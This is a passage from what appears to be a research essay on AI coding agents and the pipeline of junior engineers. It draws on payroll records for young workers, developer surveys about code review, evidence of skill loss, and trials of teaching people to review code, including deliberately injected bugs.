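Yao cites a 2019 study of robotic surgery as a precedent for AI. The study is by Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work. In this kind of surgery, an expert controls the instruments from a console and needs much less help from a trainee. Trainees therefore took less part in operations, and the approved ways of learning stopped working.

According to Beane, only a minority of trainees became competent, partly by going against the norms of their training. They specialised in robotic technique early, at the expense of general surgical training. They rehearsed away from the operating room, for example on simulators, and took on work near the limit of their ability with little supervision. A hospital could easily provide more simulators, but it could hardly adopt a policy of letting trainees struggle with little supervision. A software company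 has more freedom to do this, because a junior can break a copy of a program without hurting anyone.

The surgical robot still needed an expert, but it let the expert manage without the trainee, and agents may do the same for senior engineers. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues on accountants who lost practice because software did tasks for them. The software had no AI, and they had relied on it for more than a decade, which is long enough for people to forget, unlike the three months in the colonoscopy study. When the accountants lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

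In other cases, skill held or grew. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), whose work Yao summarises, found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. The gains were mostly among lower-rated players, and players at world-champion level didn't improve. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied call-centre staff who had an AI assistant. When the assistant was down, staff who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before getting it. This is evidence that they had learned something, though speed doesn't show whether their answers were right.

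One difference between these cases is whether people still do the part that takes skill. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to choose every move, and call-centre staff still dealt with the customer. The surgical trainees and the accountants no longer did the work they needed to practise. But this can't be the whole explanation. Doctors using detection software still have to look for adenomas, yet the experienced doctors studied by Budzyń and colleagues and the beginners studied by Orzeszko and colleagues had opposite results with the same product.

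Feedback may be part of the explanation. A chess player who misjudges a position often loses the game, but a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually never finds out. Software that marks a growth a beginner missed supplies some of that feedback. An expert already knows what adenomas look like, so the marks may teach them little while giving them a reason to look less carefully. The Norwegian results don't fully fit this explanation, since the inexperienced doctors there showed no clear lasting gain.

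Skill may also depend on whether people expect to have to work without AI. Chess tournaments ban computers, so a player who lets one do all the thinking in training will be at a disadvantage when competing. Most jobs never require people to work without AI. Yao mentions a study in which AI route suggestions made less skilled taxi drivers more productive but not more skilled. A driver has little reason to learn the streets as long as the suggestions keep coming.

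A junior who reviews an agent's work looks more like the accountants than the chess players on all three counts. The agent does the whole task, a missed error may go undiscovered for months, and few people expect to work without AI again. Employers can change some of this by having juniors write down how they would solve a problem before they see the agent's solution. The juniors then still have to think the problem through, and they find out at once where their solution differs from the agent's.

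## Payroll and hiring records for entry-level workers

Juniors need a job before they can practise working out their own solution ahead of seeing the agent's. The third link in the argument is that agents are taking over the work on which newcomers practise. Payroll and hiring records can test part of this claim because they show whether employers still hire newcomers. In the latest figures, from the second half of 2026, young Americans are falling further behind in occupations where AI could do much of the work, though economists still disagree about why.

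### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The paper follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure occupations' exposure to AI, starting with a government database that breaks each occupation down into tasks. They take other researchers' GPT-4 ratings of how easily a language model could automate each task, combine them into a score for each occupation, and sort the occupations into five groups. Software developers, customer service staff, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks rank high. The score measures what a language model could do in principle, so it doesn't show whether an employer uses AI, let alone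 agents.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

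The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their employers, and departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

By the same measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, when coding agents were still new. If AI caused most of that gap, the cause was probably chat assistants or employers' expectations of what AI would soon do. Agents could have contributed to the widening since then.

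### How the headline figure changed

People often quote smaller figures from earlier versions of the paper, 13% in August 2025 and 16% in November. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) calculated those after removing shocks to individual firms, by comparing more and less exposed jobs within each firm, month by month. For example, a company might have 100 young employees in highly exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed jobs. If it loses a big customer and cuts the highly exposed jobs to 80 and the less exposed ones to 90, the fall to 90 is attributed to the company's general trouble. Only the difference between 90 and 80 is counted, a relative decline of about 11%.

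The method can't remove a shock that affects only one kind of job. If the company had moved its programming work abroad, the loss of young programmers would still look like an effect of AI exposure.

These estimates changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the original calculation with extended data and a better method of matching job titles to occupations. For the most exposed group, the decline shrank from about 11% to about 5%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). For the second most exposed group, it grew from about 10% to 12%. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they acknowledge that these changes raise legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

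They now lead with the 19% figure, which needs no statistical model but also reflects anything else that affected the firms. The increase from 16% to 19% therefore comes mostly from the change in measure and doesn't show how fast the gap grew.

### Rival explanations

Critics have suggested other causes, according to Fortune (2026). Economists at Google pointed to interest rates, and others to over-hiring by technology companies or to remote work. Brynjolfsson told the magazine that the pattern is not going away, whatever its cause.

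Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other ways. The table shows how employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at firms that were in the data from 2018 changed in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed, between November 2022 and June 2026.

| What the comparison accounts for | Relative change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
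| Nothing else | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| How often employers offer remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to them but has little exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected goods producers, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

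Controlling for education halves the estimate, and with all three controls it is no longer statistically significant. This could be because graduates who started their careers after the pandemic learned less at university, in which case the original estimate attributes an effect of weaker education to AI. It could also be because AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's real effect. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates, so the data include few cases that could distinguish between these explanations.

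The over-hiring explanation has some support. Young people in exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed by mid-2020, early in the pandemic, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain, but the other 17 took them below their pre-pandemic position relative to the least exposed, which over-hiring can't easily explain. The pattern also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or computer occupations.

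That last test shows that employment of young people weakened outside software too, but a correction after over-hiring could still explain much of the fall among young programmers, the group that matters for code review. The test for offshoring has the same limitation. Among jobs that people can't do remotely, such as bank teller, those more exposed to AI also grew more slowly, so offshoring can't be the whole explanation. But programming is easy to send abroad, so offshoring could still have contributed to the fall among young programmers.

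The dispute about remote work is harder to settle. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes research by Lambert and Schindler, who found that the link between AI and falling junior hiring weakens once remote work is accounted for. Employers may hesitate to hire beginners who will have no colleagues nearby. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to the payroll records, and found instead that AI exposure mattered more after they accounted for remote work. Lambert and Schindler had used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and they defined juniors by the seniority of the role, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined them by age.

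The best evidence that AI reduced young workers' employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether people hand over a task or work on it together with the model. Young workers lost jobs in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, and the losses were smaller among older workers. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly work with the model. Interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. Offshoring might, because the tasks people can hand to Claude may also be ones they can send to contractors in other countries.

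### Evidence of smaller effects

Household surveys show a weaker pattern. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP records but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Most of the difference comes from education, health care and public administration, and revisions to the survey's population estimates explain part of it. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar, at 23.1 points in the ADP records and 21.3 in the survey. The payroll evidence is therefore strongest in the industries where much of the agent-written code and analysis needs checking.

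Other researchers find little effect on employment overall. Humlum and Vestergaard reached this conclusion from Danish administrative records in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, tracking the American job market, saw no widespread decline in jobs exposed to AI. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), published by the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations by how much people used Claude for them. They detected no effect on employment up to 2025, but real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference in base pay.

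Most of this is compatible with the payroll evidence. Total employment rose by about 6% in the ADP sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, so a large fall in their employment hardly affects an occupation's total.

Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) is a more direct challenge, because it studies young people and its data run to August 2026. Unemployment among recent American graduates did not jump that summer compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. The official count leaves out graduates who have given up looking for work, but including those who said they wanted a job didn't change the conclusion. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment was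 higher in occupations where remote work was more common.

A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed, so the unemployment rate might barely change even though the field has lost a future reviewer. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that for graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved to lower-paying industries.

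### What employers do when they adopt AI

Comparing employers that use AI with those that don't would be more convincing than comparing occupations. Lichtinger and Hosseini did this using American résumés and job advertisements, and found that firms adopting generative AI hired fewer juniors while keeping their senior staff. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) cites their work as evidence that entry-level jobs are becoming scarcer. But a firm that already planned to employ fewer beginners has more reason to adopt AI, and its junior hiring would fall with or without the tools. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't make the same comparison because ADP's records don't identify the firms.

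Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that juniors made up 27% of technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. Their share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said in April 2026 that they had hired fewer people because of AI. Managers rarely give such direct accounts of the cause, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that outside researchers questioned the study's framing and the motives behind it, ahead of an expected stock-market listing.

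A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer juniors. Anthropic tripled in size over the past year. If its technical departments grew at the same rate, the number of juniors in them doubled even as their share fell from 21% to 14%. A company growing that fast also hires most of its senior staff after other employers have trained them, which a whole profession can't do.

There is little sign yet that junior hiring has recovered. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that American software job listings had risen by 15%, led by senior and AI-related positions, while employment of young developers had fallen by 20%. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that entry-level listings in May 2026 were 7.5% below the previous year's level, while senior listings had risen. Beginners also faced competition from people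 with at least ten years' experience, who submitted 30% of applications for entry-level jobs.

Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) describes a survey in which most firms expected to continue hiring for entry-level jobs. Firms could give this answer even if they were hiring far fewer people, for example if they had cut their graduate intake from 50 to five.

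Data from the next year should help separate the effects of AI from those of the business cycle. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, sees growing evidence that the American job market was regaining momentum by September. If young people in exposed jobs fared worse than other workers mainly because hiring was weak, the gap should narrow as hiring picks up. If it keeps widening, a weak job market becomes a much less plausible explanation.

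### From fewer juniors to fewer reviewers

Even if AI is cutting junior jobs, the number of future reviewers might not fall by the same amount. As a hypothetical example, suppose a profession hires 100 juniors a year, and 40% of them are still in the field and senior after eight years. It gains 40 seniors a year. If each stays another 25 years, it has 1,000 seniors in total.

Now suppose employers permanently cut junior hiring by 16%, to 84 a year. Eight years later, 33.6 people become senior instead of 40.

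| Years after the cut | New seniors that year | All seniors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 33.6 | 994 |
| 12 | 33.6 | 968 |
| 17 | 33.6 | 936 |
| 32 | 33.6 | 840 |

The cut in junior hiring doesn't affect the number of seniors for eight years. Even if employers then respond quickly by hiring more juniors, those juniors take another eight years to become seniors. But the decline is slow, and if hiring recovers after three years, the profession ends up only about 19 seniors (2%) short, which few employers would notice.

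The 16% is also only a rough guide to the size of the cut, because it measures how far young workers in exposed jobs fell behind others. Actual employment of young people in those jobs fell by about 11%, and a hiring cut of that size would leave 35.6 new seniors a year. Cao cites a 25% fall in new-graduate hiring at the largest technology companies from 2023 to 2024. A 25% cut across the whole profession would leave 30 new seniors a year. But some of the graduates those companies didn't hire may have found similar work at smaller firms, so the profession wouldn't have lost them.

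Better retention could make up for the 16% cut. To get 40 seniors from 84 juniors, the profession would need to keep 48% of them instead of 40%. If the same share leaves each year, annual losses would have to fall from about 11% to 9%. That seems achievable, and the payroll records show young people have become less likely to leave their employers, though some may be staying only because nobody else is hiring. But people who change employers often stay in the same field, so fewer departures don't necessarily mean more people will become senior.

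Late entry would also limit the shortage of new seniors. If the 16 missing juniors each year found a job in the field two years late and did as well as the others, the shortage would last only two years. There is no clear sign of late entry so far. Among people aged 26 to 30, employment also grew slightly less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, though the difference could be chance.

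Faster training would let more juniors become senior, because they would have less time to leave first. With losses of 11% a year, about half would remain after six years, so 84 juniors would produce 42 seniors. Shortening training from eight years to about six and a half would be enough to offset the cut. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) suggests that AI might make this possible, because a new analyst with a good assistant can get examples, explanations and earlier analyses at once instead of picking them up over months. But analysts who produce good work sooner may not learn to judge it sooner. The programmers who learned Trio with an assistant finished their tasks but did worse on the debugging questions.

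All these calculations assume that people who become senior can review as well as today's seniors. This may be the weakest assumption, because juniors who keep their jobs may practise less. Suppose employers don't cut hiring, but agents do so much of the juniors' work that a quarter of those who become senior can't find serious errors. Payroll records would show no change, with 100 juniors hired and 40 promoted every year, but the profession would gain only 30 capable reviewers a year, fewer than the 33.6 it would gain after the 16% cut in hiring alone. If hiring also fell by 16%, it would gain about 25.

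## What companies and developers report about review

Payroll records show how many juniors employers hire, but researchers have to ask people what reviewing agents' work demands of juniors and their senior colleagues. So far, they have mostly asked programmers.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed another 2,590 in July and August 2026. The paper doesn't name the company, but its authors did the work at Microsoft. Most interviewees had very heavy review loads, and their median experience was 14 years. The survey went to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code, and about 9% responded.

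Of those asked, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as what a change is for and whether its design is sound, while 14% disagreed. AI makes this shift possible by removing many small faults before a person looks at the code. But some reviewers also have too much to read and can't check everything. One interviewee said, "I need to pick what I'll focus on." In addition, 44% agreed and 20% disagreed that code authors now discuss designs with them less in advance, so a reviewer may first hear of a design when the code is already written.

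Judging a design takes knowledge of the system and its history, which newcomers don't have. A junior developer can find a clumsy loop or a missing test and learn something from it. If AI finds those problems first, people are left to review the design, which juniors are least prepared to do.

Reviewing may also be teaching people less. Half the respondents agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, and 62% said their exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring. One interviewee felt like a "pass through" to the author's AI model. These findings give less reason to hope that junior developers can learn through review what they no longer learn by writing code. Respondents were split, however, on whether review had become less useful for maintaining an understanding of the whole codebase.

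### What has become harder

Newman and colleagues surveyed people who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, asking how often they now encountered various problems. Between 242 and 317 people answered each question.

| Problem | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
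| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| There was too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| The same kinds of mistakes kept appearing | 24% | 32% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

Inexperienced reviewers struggle most with subtly incorrect changes. Interviewees said such a change may pass its tests and fix the intended problem, but break something that only a person who knows the product would think of. In one case, a team merged an AI-written fix before noticing that it would change how nearly everyone saw their mail.

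Review is harder when the author can't explain a change. Reviewers used to ask why the author had done something a certain way, and the answer often settled the matter. Several interviewees now hear that the AI did it and the author left it alone, so they have to work out the reason themselves. They also used to read a trusted colleague's code less closely than a beginner's, but that doesn't work when they don't know how much of the code the colleague has read.

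The interviewees disagreed with the seemingly good results in the last two rows of the table. They complained of repeated mistakes and of descriptions that left out why a change was made. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with the heaviest review loads see more of the bad cases, and some of them worked on old code where AI makes more mistakes. A company that asks only its busiest reviewers would therefore get more negative answers than one that asks everybody.

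### Whether AI review helps people keep up

Of the respondents, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier. Most respondents (82%) had used AI to review. Newman and colleagues compared four measures of people's use of AI review, or exposure to it, with how hard they found it to keep up. None of the measures was linked to less difficulty, and people who used AI themselves reported slightly more difficulty.

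This doesn't show that AI review is useless, because someone with 40 changes waiting is more likely to try it than someone with four, and may still be further behind after it has helped. In the survey, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But 54% said AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient.

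The paper doesn't break its survey results down by seniority. The median respondent had ten years' experience, and only 8% had started reviewing after AI-written code arrived. Newman and colleagues say this group's experiences remain largely unknown, including whether they build the same knowledge of the code. So the survey mostly describes how people who learned to review before AI are coping with it.

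Respondents thought it most helpful for authors to check their own changes, by hand or with AI, before asking for a review. Only 12% had seen their organisation try review training or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools.

### More code and less understanding

The amount of code to review can grow quickly, judging by figures from Meta. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that the average size of human-merged changes there rose by 106% in a year, measured in significant lines of code. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and agents accounted for more than 80% of that growth. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines as a year before (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling.

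Reviewers are unlikely to volunteer for the extra reading. Houck cites earlier research in which developers wanted to spend about 7% of their time on review, or roughly three hours of a 40-hour week. The median respondent to Newman and colleagues' survey already spent six to ten hours a week on it.

Other companies report similar strain. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 45% said review capacity was their biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, and 47% said their organisations had agents review code that the same agents had written.

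CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. All three results suit its business, because firms that are short of reviewers or let agents check their own work are likely customers for a separate AI reviewer. This is a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution, though Newman and colleagues also found a shortage of time.

In the survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% were mostly checking that it ran and passed its tests. The insurance code that divides by 365 would pass that last kind of review. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system. The survey doesn't show whether reviewers without that context lacked time or experience, and more staff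 would fix only a lack of time.

### What junior developers say

*Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) is based on interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, recruited mainly through personal contacts. The interviewees used tools ranging from chat assistants to coding agents.

The title refers to a rule most of them said they followed, which was to use AI only where they could check the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do." They gave it page layouts, simple database operations and tests, and kept architecture and business rules for themselves. If juniors generally work this way, they may be giving AI less work that they can't judge than people fear.

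Two of the interviewees had broken the rule. One used AI to add Google Maps to a product without knowing the subject, and still felt uneasy after asking a colleague to review the code. The other let AI write a business rule they hadn't mastered for a financial project. The client found the error, and the team had to roll back operations. That developer was one of three whose deadlines already assumed the use of AI. The interviews can't show that the deadline caused the mistake, but a junior's own caution is a weak safeguard if the schedule leaves no time to check the work.

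The rule also depends on juniors continuing to learn things they can check. Most of them said they learned less deeply from AI than they used to from documentation and mistakes. One thought that only reviewing what AI had done created dependency. They also gave AI tasks such as debugging and reading existing code, although reviewers need those skills. Bastos and Ribeiro use the term "formative paradox" for this situation, in which employers increasingly want juniors who can judge code while AI takes over the work that used to teach them how.

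In 12 of the 13 interviews, juniors said they no longer asked seniors how to implement something, but whether what they had made fitted the company's rules and design. This might help juniors learn to review, because the answers are closer to what a reviewer has to know and harder to get from AI. But these conversations would have to happen often enough, and a senior engineer at Anthropic, quoted by Deseret News (2025), had noticed junior colleagues bringing fewer questions.

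### The paradox of supervision

The worry about losing skill also applies to experienced people. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, conducted 53 interviews and studied records of how staff used its coding agent, Claude Code. Staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%.

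By those figures, the share of work they did without Claude fell from 72% to 40% in a year. Not all of that drop is lost practice, since someone who asks Claude to explain an error message may still fix the error alone. But if practice maintains skill, people were getting less of it just as they had more output to supervise, which is the "paradox of supervision" Anthropic describes.

The paradox holds only if the skills that fade are the ones needed for supervision. Engineers who forget a command's syntax can look it up, and they hardly need it for review. Forgetting how two parts of a system depend on each other is much more serious. Staff who were less worried expected to forget details like syntax, thought they could relearn what they needed, or said they were learning faster with AI. It's unclear from the survey which kind of skill is fading, because it asked people about their skills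 and didn't test them.

In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. In the pessimistic outcome they describe, a developer becomes a "hollow orchestrator", who directs agents and approves their work but can no longer judge it. Each month the agents write more, and the developer approves more and writes less. In the better outcome, a developer who takes the time to understand one solution can judge the next, and then writes a description of a good solution for agents and colleagues to use.

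This is a concept that the paper supports with a few remarks from developers and with other research. The paper didn't measure anyone's judgment. One developer called their own knowledge of the field "the bulwark against fabrications" and feared missing more as it became outdated. The question put to developers also invited them to describe gains, so it was a poor way to find out about losses. The strongest support comes from outside software. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a study that followed clinicians for a year as they used an AI system to plan treatment, in which early gains in efficiency hid a gradual decline in their judgment.

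A different problem appears in about a quarter of the answers, where developers described work beyond their own skill, knowledge or capacity. Some built deployment pipelines they wouldn't have known how to build, or did data analysis for which they had depended on specialists. Even a senior engineer may have only a junior's ability to review such work. Most of the Brazilian juniors said they avoided doing this. But about a third of the answers mentioned understanding or learning things faster, which is consistent with what the optimists at Anthropic said.

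### Errors that nobody reports

None of these surveys can show how many errors reviewers missed, because people can report only the errors they eventually noticed. Someone who knows nothing about hospital coding could approve a dozen wrong diagnosis codes and truthfully answer that they rarely see errors. When 40% of developers say that subtly incorrect code has become more common, they are referring to errors that someone caught, in review or later. The true number of errors could have grown much more, or people could have started looking harder. Only a test with a known number of errors, like the experiments with seeded errors, can distinguish between these explanations.

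People are also poor judges of how AI affects them. Choudhuri and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up. Nearly all the juniors in Brazil said that AI creates dependence, but nearly all denied depending on it themselves. So the 78% of developers who say that AI has improved the quality of their reviews probably like it, but their answers are weak evidence of whether they catch more errors.

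Few companies have records of their own to check such answers against. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organisation tracked defects that reached users, and 24% said it tracked no review metrics. Some employers count changes instead, which rewards quick approval. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees mentioned pressure to merge three changes a week, and another said of people who submit changes that "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

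Amazon's new guideline for software engineers is meant to avoid this. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo to staff, calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed and recommends judging engineers by long-term outcomes. It also concedes that such outcomes arrive late and are hard to trace to a cause, and that the flawed counts correlate well with them for now. An error missed in review is one such outcome, since the reviewer may have changed jobs by the time it causes trouble.

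### Who may approve a change

One obvious response is to let only seniors approve agents' work, but a reported example from Amazon is disputed. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would introduce a similar rule after several failures of its shopping website. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, said that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Fortune that there was no such requirement, and later called reports of new approval rules for engineers using AI tools false.

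Reports that Amazon tightened review more generally are based on internal documents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes one, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV reported that these practices were temporary and covered about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Such practices apply based on what the code does, regardless of who wrote it.

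Amazon said that none of the failures involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Someone who knew the system well might have recognised that the advice was out of date, but a rule about approving AI-written code might not have applied.

Senior sign-off would also take a lot of time. Suppose a team has two seniors and six other engineers, and each of the six makes four AI-assisted changes a week. At half an hour per change, sign-off takes 12 hours a week, or six for each senior. Now suppose the changes double in size and their number rises by half, roughly as happened at Meta. If review time grows in proportion to the number of lines, sign-off takes 36 hours a week, or 18 for each senior. The seniors would then have a strong reason to skim, and when tired they might review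 little better than a careful junior.

Meta saves people's time by sorting code changes by risk. Its RADAR system combines AI review with fixed checks and can approve low- to medium-risk changes, while people review riskier ones. Houck reports that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. The changes it handled caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often as other changes. Most of that difference could arise because RADAR handles safer changes, which should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. Meta's engineers warn that with less human review, colleagues could share less knowledge.

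CodeRabbit considers an engineer's record as well as a change's risk when deciding what needs human review. Its chief executive told Kerner that most low-risk changes there ship without human review, but that engineers who ship risky changes without asking for review must have their work reviewed until their record improves. This policy rewards good judgment instead of years of service. It works only if the company can trace defects to the engineers who introduced them, which most firms in the LeadDev survey apparently couldn't do.

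Some organisations have contradictory rules about whether people should review code. Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that people must not review code. Guidelines from Debian, a free operating system, and from the security organisation OWASP require human review of every change. At Google, AI-generated code rose from 25% of new code in October 2024 to 75%, and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

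Outside technology companies, practice varies even more. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defence and aviation. One worked on driver-assistance systems that may fail no more than once in 100 million hours. Another worked for a government ministry where 94% of staff used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the policies on its use. Bosch and colleagues argue that an organisation should match the authority it gives AI to its safeguards, including how well it maintains its workforce's skills. They based this hypothesis on the interviews and haven't yet tested it.

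*The End of Code Review* takes the strongest position against routine human review, but it would still have people review design decisions with long-lived consequences, the security-critical parts of regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. These reviews need a company's most experienced people. Sorting changes by risk removes the easy reviews on which juniors might have started, so they would have to reach that level some other way. Senior sign-off at least puts juniors' work in front of someone who could teach them, if that person has time to explain what was wrong.

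## Trials of teaching people to review

If juniors can no longer pick up reviewing from easy changes at work, someone could teach it to them directly. The second link in the argument would be much weaker if a few weeks of lessons and exercises could produce a competent reviewer. Researchers have tried teaching review to programming students and, for much longer, to scientists who review each other's papers. None of the trials involved checking an agent's work.

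### Bugs put in on purpose

Beginners get little practice at catching AI's mistakes because AI usually solves beginners' exercises correctly. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, addressed this by adding bugs to correct programs. Students on an introductory course at the University of Auckland described a program in words, and an AI assistant (not an agent) wrote it in C. The system then ran the program against hidden tests. If the program failed, the student saw it unchanged, with what the researchers call a natural bug. If it passed, the AI model added a small, realistic bug before the student saw it. For instance, a program meant to count negative numbers might add two for each one it finds.

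The system did this to nearly every correct answer, so students could rarely finish by asking the AI again and usually had to repair the code themselves. The study covers 917 students and 2,636 sessions, in which students responded to buggy code 6,071 times. They solved the task in 90% of sessions. The table shows what they did when the first program in a session had a bug.

| | Injected bug | Natural bug |
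|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 68% | 45% |
| Asked the AI again first | 31% | 52% |
| Succeeded after editing | 92% | 63% |
| Succeeded after asking again | 88% | 43% |
| Succeeded overall | 90% | 51% |
| Typical (median) size of the edit | 4 characters | 24 characters |

These figures don't show how often students would have noticed a bug on their own. Students were warned that the AI was likely to make mistakes, and the hidden tests showed them whenever a program failed. They could also edit and rerun the code as often as they liked. Someone reviewing an agent's work often has to determine whether anything is wrong.

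The success rate after asking again reflects the AI's performance more than the students'. A request counts as successful if the AI's next program was correct before the system injected another bug. When the bug in the previous program was also injected, the AI had already solved the task once.

Injected bugs were easier to fix because the program was one small change away from being right. Natural bugs often arose because the student had described the task badly or the AI had misunderstood it. Exercises with injected bugs therefore give people practice at reading code closely, but less at recognising a program that solves the wrong problem, which reviewers of agents' work also need to do.

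About half the students said the bugs were easy to find and fix, and many wrote that they had practised debugging and understanding code. But Pădurean and colleagues had no control group and didn't test anyone afterwards, so nobody knows whether the students became better reviewers.

### AI that teaches without giving the answer

*AI Cosmos* (2026), by a team at Tsinghua University, did test people afterwards, but on writing programs rather than reviewing them. The team randomly assigned students to learn competitive programming in one of three ways. One group used an ordinary chatbot. Another used the same AI model acting as a teacher that wouldn't give full solutions. The third used the team's own system, which also withheld full solutions but let students write, run and debug code alongside the conversation.

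In each of two sessions, students solved one problem with AI, a second with help only if they needed it, and a third alone. A week later they tried two new problems. Two experts, who didn't know which group each student was in, graded how completely each program carried out the intended method.

| Group | People | Average score out of 100 | Problems mastered, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 17 | 61.5 | 0.76 |
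| AI teacher | 18 | 49.8 | 0.50 |
| AI Cosmos | 19 | 68.0 | 1.11 |

The differences in score could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). The AI Cosmos group did significantly better on mastery than the group with the AI teacher. The team recruited 140 students but analyzed only the 54 who finished. Some of the rest already knew the material, and others never took the first test or dropped out.

The students who could only talk to a teacher did worst, and those who could also run their code and watch it fail did best. This fits Shen and Tamkin's explanation that programmers learned Trio by running into errors. If the pattern is real, withholding answers isn't enough to make AI a good teacher.

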